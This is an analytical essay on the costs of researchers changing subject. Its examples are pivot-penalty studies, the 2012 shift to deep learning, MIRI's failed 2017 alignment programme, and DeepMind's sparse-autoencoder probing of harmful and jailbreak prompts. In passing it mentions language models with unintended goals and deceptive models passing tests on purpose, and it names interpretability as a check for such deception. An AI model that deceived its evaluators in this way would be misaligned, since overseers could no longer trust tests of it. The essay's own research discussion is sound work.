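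In more than four-fifths of fields, scientists who wrote Covid papers had longer careers and more successful earlier work than colleagues who did not. They had 1.5 more coauthors on average, and unusually often worked with people they had never published with before. A researcher who joins a team with the missing knowledge can contribute without learning all of it herself, which is probably a large part of why scientists moved to Covid research so fast. Covid papers were also less likely to list a grant, so many of these scientists may have started before they had funding for the work.

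It was too early to count citations, so the team scored each paper by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that became hits. Covid papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size, but they also involved larger pivots, which cancelled most of this advantage. The penalty for pivoting held in large and small teams, with and without new coauthors, and with and without a grant, though new colleagues and funding may have improved a paper's chances.

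The penalty appeared in 59.5% of fields for Covid papers, against 89.5% for other papers in 2020. Some fields had very few Covid papers, so part of this difference is probably noise. Newcomers may also lose less when nobody has worked on a subject for long. If so, researchers might lose less by moving to a new alignment agenda than by moving to one in which others already have years of practice.

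### Changing discipline before a career begins

Unlike most entrants, the researchers in these studies already had a research record when they changed subject. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who change subject when they apply for a PhD. It covers 171,347 applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The paper measures the distance between subjects on a scale from 0 to 1, using published estimates based on the wording of about 10 million abstracts. The average distance for those who changed subject was 0.305.

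Applicants who made an average-sized change of subject were 0.80 percentage points less likely to be admitted, a relative fall of 5.3% from the overall admission rate of 15%. Having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a 4-point scale had about the same effect. Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades to begin with, but the estimate adjusts for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's university and other differences.

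Those who enrolled took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had stayed in the same subject. Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how many papers the two groups published or how often others cited them, either on average or among the most successful students. The evidence on publications is weak, though, because the researchers found no publication record for 28% of the students and assumed they had published nothing. The graduation results also cover only students the university had admitted. If committees are good at spotting applicants who will cope with a new subject, a typical applicant would have more trouble.

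A recommendation letter from someone in the new subject seemed to help. An average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points for applicants without such a letter and by about 0.3 for those with one, a 74% smaller drop. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on both of the alternative measures that Xiang and colleagues tried. The letter itself may not be what helps, because an applicant usually has to take a course or do some research in the new subject to get one, and so may already have made part of the move.

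Someone who wants to join an alignment agenda from another field could get a recommendation and some of the agenda's tacit knowledge by doing a short project with a person who already works on it. The admissions penalty is small, and the slower graduation fits the idea that entrants also need time to retrain.

### Objections

An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that willingness to enter new fields is valuable and blames the penalty on scientific incentives that punish it. If so, citations reflect what scientists reward, and the pivot penalty is weak evidence about the quality of the work. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) gives some support to this view. It finds that scientists who switch topics produce work that is more novel, more interdisciplinary and more likely to disrupt what came before, though that work may score lower on the usual measures.

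Hill and colleagues can reply that inventors and investors, who have no stake in academic fashion, also value large-pivot work less. This reply is fairly strong for research with commercial uses. It is weaker for alignment, where the most valuable result might be a warning about a method that everyone is using. No company would patent such a warning, and few authors would want to cite it. Even so, the objection succeeds only if citations undervalue work more when its author has changed subject, and by enough to account for most of the gap.

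Other studies disagree about how switching topics affects scientists' output. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) grouped each scientist's papers into topics by their shared references, rather than measuring pivot size. Frequent switchers got fewer citations per paper at every stage of their careers. They also published less if they switched a lot in their first 12 years, but more if they switched a lot later on. *Become a better you* (2021) finds no link between how far scientists change direction and how quickly they publish. Together, these results suggest that established researchers who switch keep publishing at about the same rate, and that the drawback is mainly fewer citations per paper. Both studies show correlations, so productive people may simply have more freedom to switch.

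The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, had one expert assess the 2024 version of the pivot penalty study (Kao and Reinstein 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator praises the study's broad scope and strong data but thinks it gives too little coverage to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator adds that the rewards for a pivot may come later, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that the measure might be better based on fields than on journals.

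The 2024 version already addressed some of these concerns. The team had counted citations over different time windows, and the published paper reports a similar penalty after two, five and ten years, so rewards that arrive within a decade do not explain it. They had also recalculated pivot size from 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. The concern about benefits is harder to answer, because a scientist who takes a method to a new field may help many people there, and a measure based on her own papers would miss most of that value.

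### What pivot size would say about alignment

Hill and colleagues' results don't apply directly to alignment, because most moves between agendas would probably count as small under their measure. Researchers in interpretability and scalable oversight publish at the same few conferences and cite many of the same venues, including the preprint server arXiv. The database records a preprint's series as its venue, so all arXiv preprints may well count as coming from a single journal.

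Suppose an interpretability researcher's recent papers cite arXiv preprints 60 times and two machine learning conferences 20 times each. Her first paper on scalable oversight then cites arXiv 30 times and each conference 5 times. Her pivot size is only 0.02, even though she may have changed her question, most of her tools and half of the people she talks to. If she moved to the learning-theoretic agenda instead and cited mostly mathematics journals, her pivot size would be close to 1. The measure ranks the two moves correctly, but it makes the first look almost effortless, although it took six months of retraining in the earlier example.

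The measure can also make a researcher seem to have changed subject when she hasn't. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who cited only the latest proceedings would have a pivot size of 1 every year, even if she never changed subject. Hill and colleagues give this as a possible reason why three small areas of computer science, including distributed computing, lack the penalty seen in the larger areas.

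A measure based on the text of papers, like the ones Myers and Xiang used, would avoid both problems by comparing what an alignment researcher's papers are about before and after a move, instead of where the work they cite was published. It would still miss much of the tacit skill that a mover has to rebuild, so even a good text measure might understate how hard some moves are.

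## How vision and language researchers moved to deep learning

The scientists in the pivot studies mostly changed subject one at a time. Between 2012 and 2014, nearly all the researchers competing to make computers recognize objects in photographs switched together from techniques they had refined for years to deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples what to look for. Researchers who work on human language made the same move soon afterwards. Both groups kept their subject and changed only their methods, so the two cases show how fast a field can change when conditions favour it.

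### Vision before and after 2012

Before 2012, an image-recognition program usually worked in stages. Researchers wrote procedures that measured features of small patches of an image. One such procedure, SIFT, recorded the directions in which the brightness changed. Another stage summarized thousands of these measurements as one long list of numbers, often a Fisher vector. Finally, a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, learned from labelled examples which lists went with which objects. Most of the researchers' skill went into designing the early stages by hand.

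*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ended this approach. The organizers gave every team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object, and tested their programs on at least 100,000 more. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

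In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters that it learns from the data. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. Its error rate was 16.4%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using Fisher vectors, had 26.2%, and the next three teams were between 27.0% and 29.6%. The previous year's winner had reached 25.8% on a slightly different set of objects, so the older methods seemed to have stopped improving. The organizers estimated that the choice of test photographs could shift each score by less than half a percentage point either way, so chance in that choice could not explain a gap of nearly ten points.

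Russakovsky and colleagues describe the spread of deep networks in words for the later years, without exact counts:

| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Who used deep neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Not the winner |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Not the winner |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | The winner |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | The "vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | "Almost all teams" |

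Some of this change came from new teams, but established groups also moved. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with SIFT and Fisher vectors. It reached 15.2% in 2013, slightly better than Toronto's result the year before, and 7.3% in 2014, when it came second with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers. If full productivity means being near the front of the field, the group took between one and two years to retrain. That is two to four times the six months assumed earlier for a move from interpretability to scalable oversight, though the group still produced results during that time.

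Oxford's move was unusually successful. The Tokyo researchers who came second in 2012 had an error rate of 24.4% in 2013 and 18.3% in 2014, still worse than Toronto's first attempt. Xerox's European research centre, which won in 2011, does not appear among the teams for 2013 or 2014, though it may have continued to do good work outside the contest. The older skills also kept some value for a while. In 2013, a University of Amsterdam team used hand-designed colour features, then adjusted the scores with a convolutional network, to win the harder task of finding every object in a picture.

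### Who stayed in language research

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT was making the field famous. The older interviewees had already been through one change of method, when statistical models replaced hand-written grammar rules around the end of the 1990s.

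Interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply the new method from an important paper to every task they can think of, and only later turn to its flaws. Most interviewees looked down on this early work as easy and obvious, but it was likely to succeed and tended to attract citations. One joked that the way to find his own contributions of this kind was to sort his papers from most cited to least. This is one reason moving to a new method can be attractive despite the usual pivot penalty, at least for people who move early.

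Several skills lost value. Interviewees remembered spending as much as 90% of their time rewriting other people's methods from scratch, which became largely unnecessary once researchers released their code in common frameworks. One teacher had required students to build methods themselves so that they understood every detail, but gave this up because the methods had become too complicated. The time new students needed to get started fell from six months to a few weeks, and some students with no background in computer science could build applications by writing instructions to a language model.

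Linguistic expertise lost value too. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. We can't tell from these interviews how many left or how many others retrained, because Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to people with at least three publications in the field, and they acknowledge that their sample consists of those who succeeded and persisted. A third of the academics they interviewed were late in their careers, so long experience in older methods did not prevent these researchers from staying. But a researcher can stay by supervising students who know the new method, without learning all of it herself.

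### Why the change was so fast

The ImageNet competition gave everyone the same clear evidence. A researcher who doubted neural networks did not have to trust the Toronto team's judgement, because the organizers had tested all the programs on the same photographs. She could also see what to do next, because the team had published its method and she could measure her progress with it on the same data.

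She could also borrow much of what she needed. Oxford built its 2014 entry on Caffe, a free program for training convolutional networks, and three other teams that year listed it among their sources. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that deep learning's main ideas, which dated from the 1950s and 1980s, became practical at large scale only in the 2010s, when suitable chips, software and data were available. Hooker calls such accidents of timing a "hardware lottery".

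The old and new methods also had much in common. Vision researchers already trained classifiers on labelled examples, so they knew how to minimize error in small steps and how to check that a program had not just memorized its training data. The Amsterdam team had trained its support vector machine on a GPU in 2011. Vision researchers had to learn how to design and train deep networks, but they could still use their mathematics and programming skills.

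The field was also growing quickly, so newcomers could start with deep learning instead of switching to it. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that 94% of the AI papers posted to arXiv by August 2020 dated from after 2012, and 60% from after 2018. Some of this growth reflects a new habit of posting papers to arXiv, and established researchers wrote many of the papers. Even so, newcomers can shift a field to new methods while many of its older members change very little.

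### A cheap sensor and its newcomers

The Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox console in November 2010, shows more directly how a cheap tool changes who works on a subject. Researchers who used computers to track movement in three dimensions had been using cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing their own software to clean up and interpret the images. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of this processing itself. Within a week of the launch, a Spanish undergraduate had written free software that let it work with ordinary computers.

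Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used a database of engineering and computer science papers to follow 12,549 researchers who had worked on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 newcomers (43% of the total) who first published on it afterwards. They used difference-in-differences, as Hill and colleagues did for retractions, with comparison groups that had similar publication records and numbers of coauthors before the launch.

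Both specialists and newcomers published more, covered a wider range of topics and moved further from their earlier work, and the effects were larger for the newcomers. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants. A motion-sensing specialist adapted his field's techniques to diagnosing malaria. The specialists could spend the time the toy saved them on other problems, so it did not simply replace them.

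The study probably overstates the benefit to newcomers, because it leaves out those who bought a Kinect but never published about motion sensing. The main sample also contains only researchers who published both before and after the launch, so it cannot show how many specialists gave up research. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that the low price may explain part of the effect, especially for newcomers, though they think it mattered more that the device replaced specialized skill.

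### What the fields lost

One interviewee in language research complained that everybody "collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Not all of them used it, but only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of the archive's papers in a single year. Shared software reinforces this concentration, because a project that fits the standard tools takes much less work than one that does not. It can also spread mistakes, and one interviewee described widely used evaluation code that made an unstated assumption about its input and produced "massively inflated" scores.

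Klinger and colleagues measured the narrowing of AI research by sorting papers into several hundred topics. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of topics, pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of the research, and dᵢⱼ is how far apart they are, based on how rarely they occur in the same papers. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. Counting the pair once, D is 0.2 if each topic has half the research, and 0.072 if one has 90%.

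Research diversity rose sharply after 2012, as researchers tried deep learning on many new problems, and then stagnated from about 2017. The share of research on symbolic methods, which use explicit logic and rules, declined. However, the diversity index measures shares, and a topic's share can shrink even as its number of papers grows. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some diversity may come from inertia or a lack of skills rather than good ideas. The findings are therefore evidence that researchers crowded into deep learning, but not proof that the field abandoned anything valuable.

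The benchmarks may have contributed to this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites work by Koch and Peterson, who argue that support vector machines and several other methods faded so quickly after about 2014 partly because the standard tests suited deep learning, which researchers can reliably improve by making models bigger. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning by its ideas, says that the ranking of two methods often depends on which test set researchers choose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. The ten-point gap on ImageNet in 2012 was too large to be explained this way, but most improvements are much smaller.

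Benchmarks had also held neural networks back. Some language researchers blamed the long neglect of neural networks, until about 2011, on funders who only supported ideas that scored well immediately. Others thought the field had needed measurement to move away from elegant theories that didn't work. Both may be right. Deep learning could take over so fast in 2012 because a few people had kept working on neural networks through the years when benchmark scores gave them little reason to.

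### Which of these conditions hold for alignment

Alignment researchers who run experiments on language models already have most of the practical advantages that vision and language researchers had when they moved to deep learning, because they can share code and keep their general skills when they change agenda. A good free library could make an agenda easier to work on, roughly as the Kinect did for motion sensing. Few of these advantages would help an experimenter move to agent foundations.

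Alignment is also growing more slowly than AI research did. A field that grew steadily by 20% a year would have published about a quarter of its papers in the latest 20 months, compared with the 60% that Klinger and colleagues found. Alignment would therefore have to rely more on people already in the field, who would need to unlearn some of what they know.

The condition that alignment most obviously lacks is a clear signal of whether a method works. Everyone could agree on whether a program had recognized a photograph of a dog. Alignment researchers have no such test of whether a method would keep a far more capable system safe, and some of the failures they worry about may not appear until that system exists. Interpretability researchers can test their methods on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real aim, but they can disagree about what a poor score means. A specialist whose agenda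 is failing may therefore be able to explain away each disappointing result for years without being unreasonable.

Vision researchers learned in the same week that their method had lost and which method had won. An alignment agenda could fail before anyone found a better one, and its researchers would then have to choose among several unproven alternatives.

Funders could create clearer signals for parts of the field, for example by planting a known flaw in a language model and rewarding whichever team found it most reliably. This would probably help researchers change methods sooner, but it would also draw them to the methods that best find planted flaws, whether or not those methods would find natural ones. A researcher working on agent foundations would have nothing to enter, and if funders judged her by the contest, they would be treating her the way neural network researchers were treated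 before 2011.

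## The failure of MIRI's 2017 research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began an ambitious new alignment programme in 2017. It abandoned the programme in December 2020 without knowing what to do instead, and did not announce a new top priority until January 2024. MIRI had no equivalent of the ImageNet contest from which it could learn that its approach had failed or what to try next.

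### What MIRI set out to build

MIRI's main line of work since 2014 had been agent foundations. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) announced some "very preliminary" new directions alongside it. Senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might arrive sooner than they had expected. They planned to keep the new work private at first because they were unsure whether it would also help others build AGI faster.

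Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the aims more fully in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), published that November. Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in many small steps that each slightly reduce its errors. Soares worried that a system trained this way could end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. He also thought such a system would be too opaque to align in practice.

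MIRI therefore looked for a different general method for building capable systems, one that would be transparent from the start. The new method did not have to be as fast or efficient as gradient descent. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical functions. They often thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into kinds so that a computer can check whether they fit together.

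The programme needed new people. Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Recruits did not need a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning, but they had to be about as capable as a top Google programmer and willing to work in Berkeley. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. It had added two after the first year and eight by December 2019, and a ninth due in February would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). MIRI's budget grew from about $2.25 million planned for 2017 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic.

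### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon. A year later he reported "steady progress", though slower than expected. He had hoped for exciting results by then but had spent much of his time clearing up his own confusions. He still expected such results "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

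In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. He did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

Detecting the failure therefore took 44 months from April 2017, the last 12 of them after MIRI had publicly admitted its disappointment. One reason was that the team had little to measure its progress against. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His evidence of progress in 2019 was that he felt less confused each week, but a researcher growing fluent in a mistaken theory would probably feel the same.

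In 2020 many of the researchers moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked together in small groups. This may have helped the team notice that the programme was failing. Staff felt that, as a result of the move, they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments on the most important questions and changed direction more often. MIRI described leaving the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes in direction.

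MIRI then spent 2021 and 2022 reconsidering its strategy. It did some smaller-scale research, but its leaders found no new agenda they wanted to make central. In January 2024, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, though it would still support some technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, confirmed the change.

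MIRI announced its new priority 37 months after the "largely failed" verdict and 81 months after the programme began. The gap is somewhat shorter if measured to 2023, when MIRI says it began the change. Either way, this delay differs from the retraining time in the formula k = s/T, which assumes that a researcher already knows what she will work on next. If the researcher in the earlier example, with five years left and six months of retraining ahead of her, first spends three unproductive years looking for something to retrain for, her loss rises from 10% to 70% of her remaining work.

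### Where the people went

MIRI's 2020 update describes what happened to the programme's staff but gives no numbers. Some were leaving because MIRI was moving away from work they were particularly suited for. Others were trying to rescue the programme, for example by finding mistakes in how the team had approached it, and the rest were exploring other ideas. MIRI pointed out that the rescue attempts took time away from finding a better plan.

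Researchers outside the programme did not lose their subject in the same way. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019 to study how to stop machine learning systems from acquiring unintended goals. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic, an AI company that trains large models. It could use what he knew because his work had always concerned ordinary machine learning. Haskell and type theory would have been less useful there, though a strong programmer can learn another language.

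The agent foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, outlasted the 2017 programme by three and a half years. It left MIRI at the end of June 2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky had become steadily more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce major results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with MIRI handling its money, but decided that it was better to part.

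Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussions about the team's future took up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he then had to apply for grants and jobs. More than a month after leaving, he had no funding and had set up a page where readers could pay him directly. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research rather than switch. He planned to keep studying the conditions under which a self-modifying AI system would preserve properties such as safety.

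The research also continued elsewhere, although agent foundations now makes up a smaller share of alignment papers than it once did. MIRI used to support Vanessa Kosoy's work on her learning-theoretic agenda as a research associate. She now has separate funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), an Israeli organization that works mainly on AI policy.

MIRI built its new teams largely by hiring. It spent much of 2024 recruiting and training staff, and at the end of that year it still wanted more communications specialists and more researchers on technical governance, the study of how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI. Among existing staff, Soares and Yudkowsky changed roles the most, moving from research to public argument. Their book on the danger of superhuman AI appeared in September 2025, 20 months after MIRI announced the new priority.

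MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and describes a sample international treaty and six papers that the governance team wrote for a workshop at a large machine learning conference. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI systems.

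### The case for dropping slow work

Soares argued in 2020 that alignment researchers are working under a deadline, because a solution that arrives after AGI may be useless. If work is going slowly enough, he wrote, "we're better off giving up" and turning to something that could realistically be ready in time for the first AGI systems.

Under Becker's economics, a specialist should stay when her agenda's prospects worsen slightly. That advice reverses if the agenda cannot be finished in time, however good she is at it. An agenda that needs 20 years is worth little if only ten remain, unless its partial results are useful on their own.

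The difficulty is that MIRI had no better project to move to. Suppose the old programme has a chance p of succeeding before the deadline. Researchers who drop it have a chance r of finding a better one, which then has a chance q of succeeding in the time that remains. They should all drop the old programme only if

r × q > p.

If p is 2%, r is one in four and q is 10%, dropping the programme gives a 2.5% chance of success, slightly better than staying. If the search takes so long that q falls to 6%, the chance is only 1.5%, and staying would have been better. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how long the search takes as well as how slow the old work is. A group can also divide its people between rescue and search, as MIRI did in 2020.

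Judging whether research is too slow is also hard, because results come unevenly. In 2017, MIRI published Soares's forecasts for five areas of its public research, alongside his forecasts and ratings for the previous two years on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the ten earlier forecasts were exactly right, but four were wrong by two points or more. The largest miss was for 2016, when Soares predicted limited progress (a 1) in the study of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, then rated the result a 4. A programme that looks too slow one year may therefore do much better the next, though in two of the other misses, progress fell short of the forecast.

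MIRI's staff also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In 2017 they thought there was a medium-to-high probability that it would not arrive by 2035. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, but the mean was 14.6. If the longer estimates are right, the programme MIRI abandoned in 2020 might have had more than a decade left to run.

The field loses more from dropping an agenda when few others are working on it. If an interpretability team disbanded, hundreds of people could continue its work, but hardly anybody outside MIRI knew the details of the 2017 programme. Its unpublished results and the team's tacit knowledge are probably hard to recover now. Some readers of MIRI's 2024 announcement raised a similar worry about agent foundations. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that such theory might be critical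 and should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with the research. After talking to the agent foundations team, this reader decided that the team would be better off independent, because it could raise its own money and set its own agenda.

Another reader asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research that could use the extra time gained by a halt to AI development. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. So the deadline cannot be the whole reason for that decision, because a successful halt would postpone the deadline without making a research direction more promising.

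### Specialized skill and the other causes

Specialized skill explains some of the departures in 2020, since MIRI says people left because the new direction suited them less. It probably also contributed to the break with the agent foundations team in 2024, because campaigning and policy work use little of a mathematician's knowledge. At least one staff member thought MIRI was giving up its advantage, and argued that research would remain its greater strength in the medium to long term. By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team could still use much of its skill when it later changed its aim.

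MIRI went 37 months without a new priority because its leaders could not find an agenda they believed in. If retraining had been the main obstacle, MIRI would have chosen a new agenda soon after December 2020 and then been slow to become good at it. Its leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals, and the failure of their own programme did not make them more hopeful about anybody else's. They did not expect their next directions to resemble the ones popular elsewhere.

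That pessimism may partly be an effect of specialization. MIRI had long required new researchers to share its research taste closely, and Soares wrote in 2018 that its staff shared a taste for getting the foundations right. People chosen that way may find work on existing AI systems shallow even when it's the best work available. They may also be right that it is shallow, and the record is not enough to tell. Myers similarly could not tell whether scientists avoided a new subject because it took too much effort to learn or because they disliked it.

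MIRI could afford to retrain people or hire new ones, so money was not the obstacle. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in 2020, and MIRI (2024) reports that it did not need to raise more funds for some time afterwards. Its reserves at the end of 2024 would cover just over two years of spending. The laboratories that Tham studied, by contrast, lost staff because a grant came late.

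Secrecy probably made the failure slower to detect and more damaging. Soares had expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders, trouble recruiting, and trouble showing donors that the work was worth supporting. He accepted them because researchers said they thought more freely in private, and because he believed outsiders would gain little from half-finished ideas. Demski came to disagree, and thinks secret research goes significantly slower because it lacks feedback. Secrecy may also have made it harder for people who left to move to other work, since they had few papers to show a new employer. It still affects how outsiders judge the institute. A reader who commented on the fundraising appeal of MIRI (2025) asked for a list of its outputs over several years, because it had withheld most of its work.

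Secrecy cannot be the main cause, though, because MIRI's leaders also lost hope in the agent foundations work, much of which the team published. Both programmes needed progress on very hard problems, and the 2017 one also had to find a substitute for the method behind nearly all of modern AI. That method kept improving. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed some staff more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic. A team with different skills would have faced the same problem, with the same shrinking amount of time to solve it.

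## Google DeepMind's interpretability team changes its aim

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering language models. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique it hoped would help achieve that aim. In spring 2025 its own experiments gave evidence against the technique, and in December it announced a different approach. Unlike MIRI, which had given up an ambitious aim in 2020, the team soon found other problems on which it could use most of what it knew.

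### What the team hoped to do

For each word or part of a word a language model processes, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Developers choose how a model learns, but not what these numbers come to represent. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a model's internals, and the most ambitious want a complete account of the computation that a person can follow. Developers could use such an account to check a model for hidden deception directly, instead of relying on tests that a deceptive model might pass on purpose.

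Researchers can't read a network's activations one number at a time, because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

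A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations, x, as a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximate copy of x from the few active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a pattern of activations that the autoencoder learns for feature i, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

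‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the number of active features small, the autoencoder tends to learn features that stand for something recognizable. One of the team's features, for example, seemed to respond to question marks. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

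If the method had worked well enough, researchers could have turned any activation into a short list of concepts. The team built autoencoders for larger models, designed better ways to train them, and released a free set called Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models. But nobody has a correct list of the concepts a language model uses, so the team could not check the features its autoencoders found against one.

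### The experiment that changed minds

In spring 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on the team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task. They chose detecting harmful user requests because other people care about this problem and anyone can measure success without referring to interpretability.

The usual tool for this job is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations:

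score = w · x + c

The probe learns the weights w and the constant c from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It can use every number in x, so it might rely on incidental patterns in the training prompts, such as their punctuation. The team reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to do this, and so should work better on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

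The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They kept 1,014 similar prompts for checking. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless framings that were not in the training prompts. The probes read the activations at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

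Smith and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the dissimilar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features did well on the similar prompts but distinctly worse on the dissimilar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

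The researchers also trained ordinary probes on x̂, the autoencoder's copy of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the autoencoders that had the extra chat training. If these are differences in AUROC, a probe on the copy would misrank about one pair in 20 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the original. The copy had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

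The autoencoders were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. The question-mark feature was one of the best at separating the two collections, which led the team to realize that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental formatting differences before the final comparison. The ordinary probes also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

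### How much one failure can show

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. The autoencoders may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. They may also have represented the accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so that training a probe on them did not favor the real ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and then even a perfect autoencoder would not have helped. After the experiment, the researchers were less sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat an ordinary probe, so the experiment also tested a guess about which probes generalize.

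The team called the result disheartening but not enough to change course by itself. Other groups were having similar trouble. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes with few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels, and data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising early results that disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong rival method, although they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

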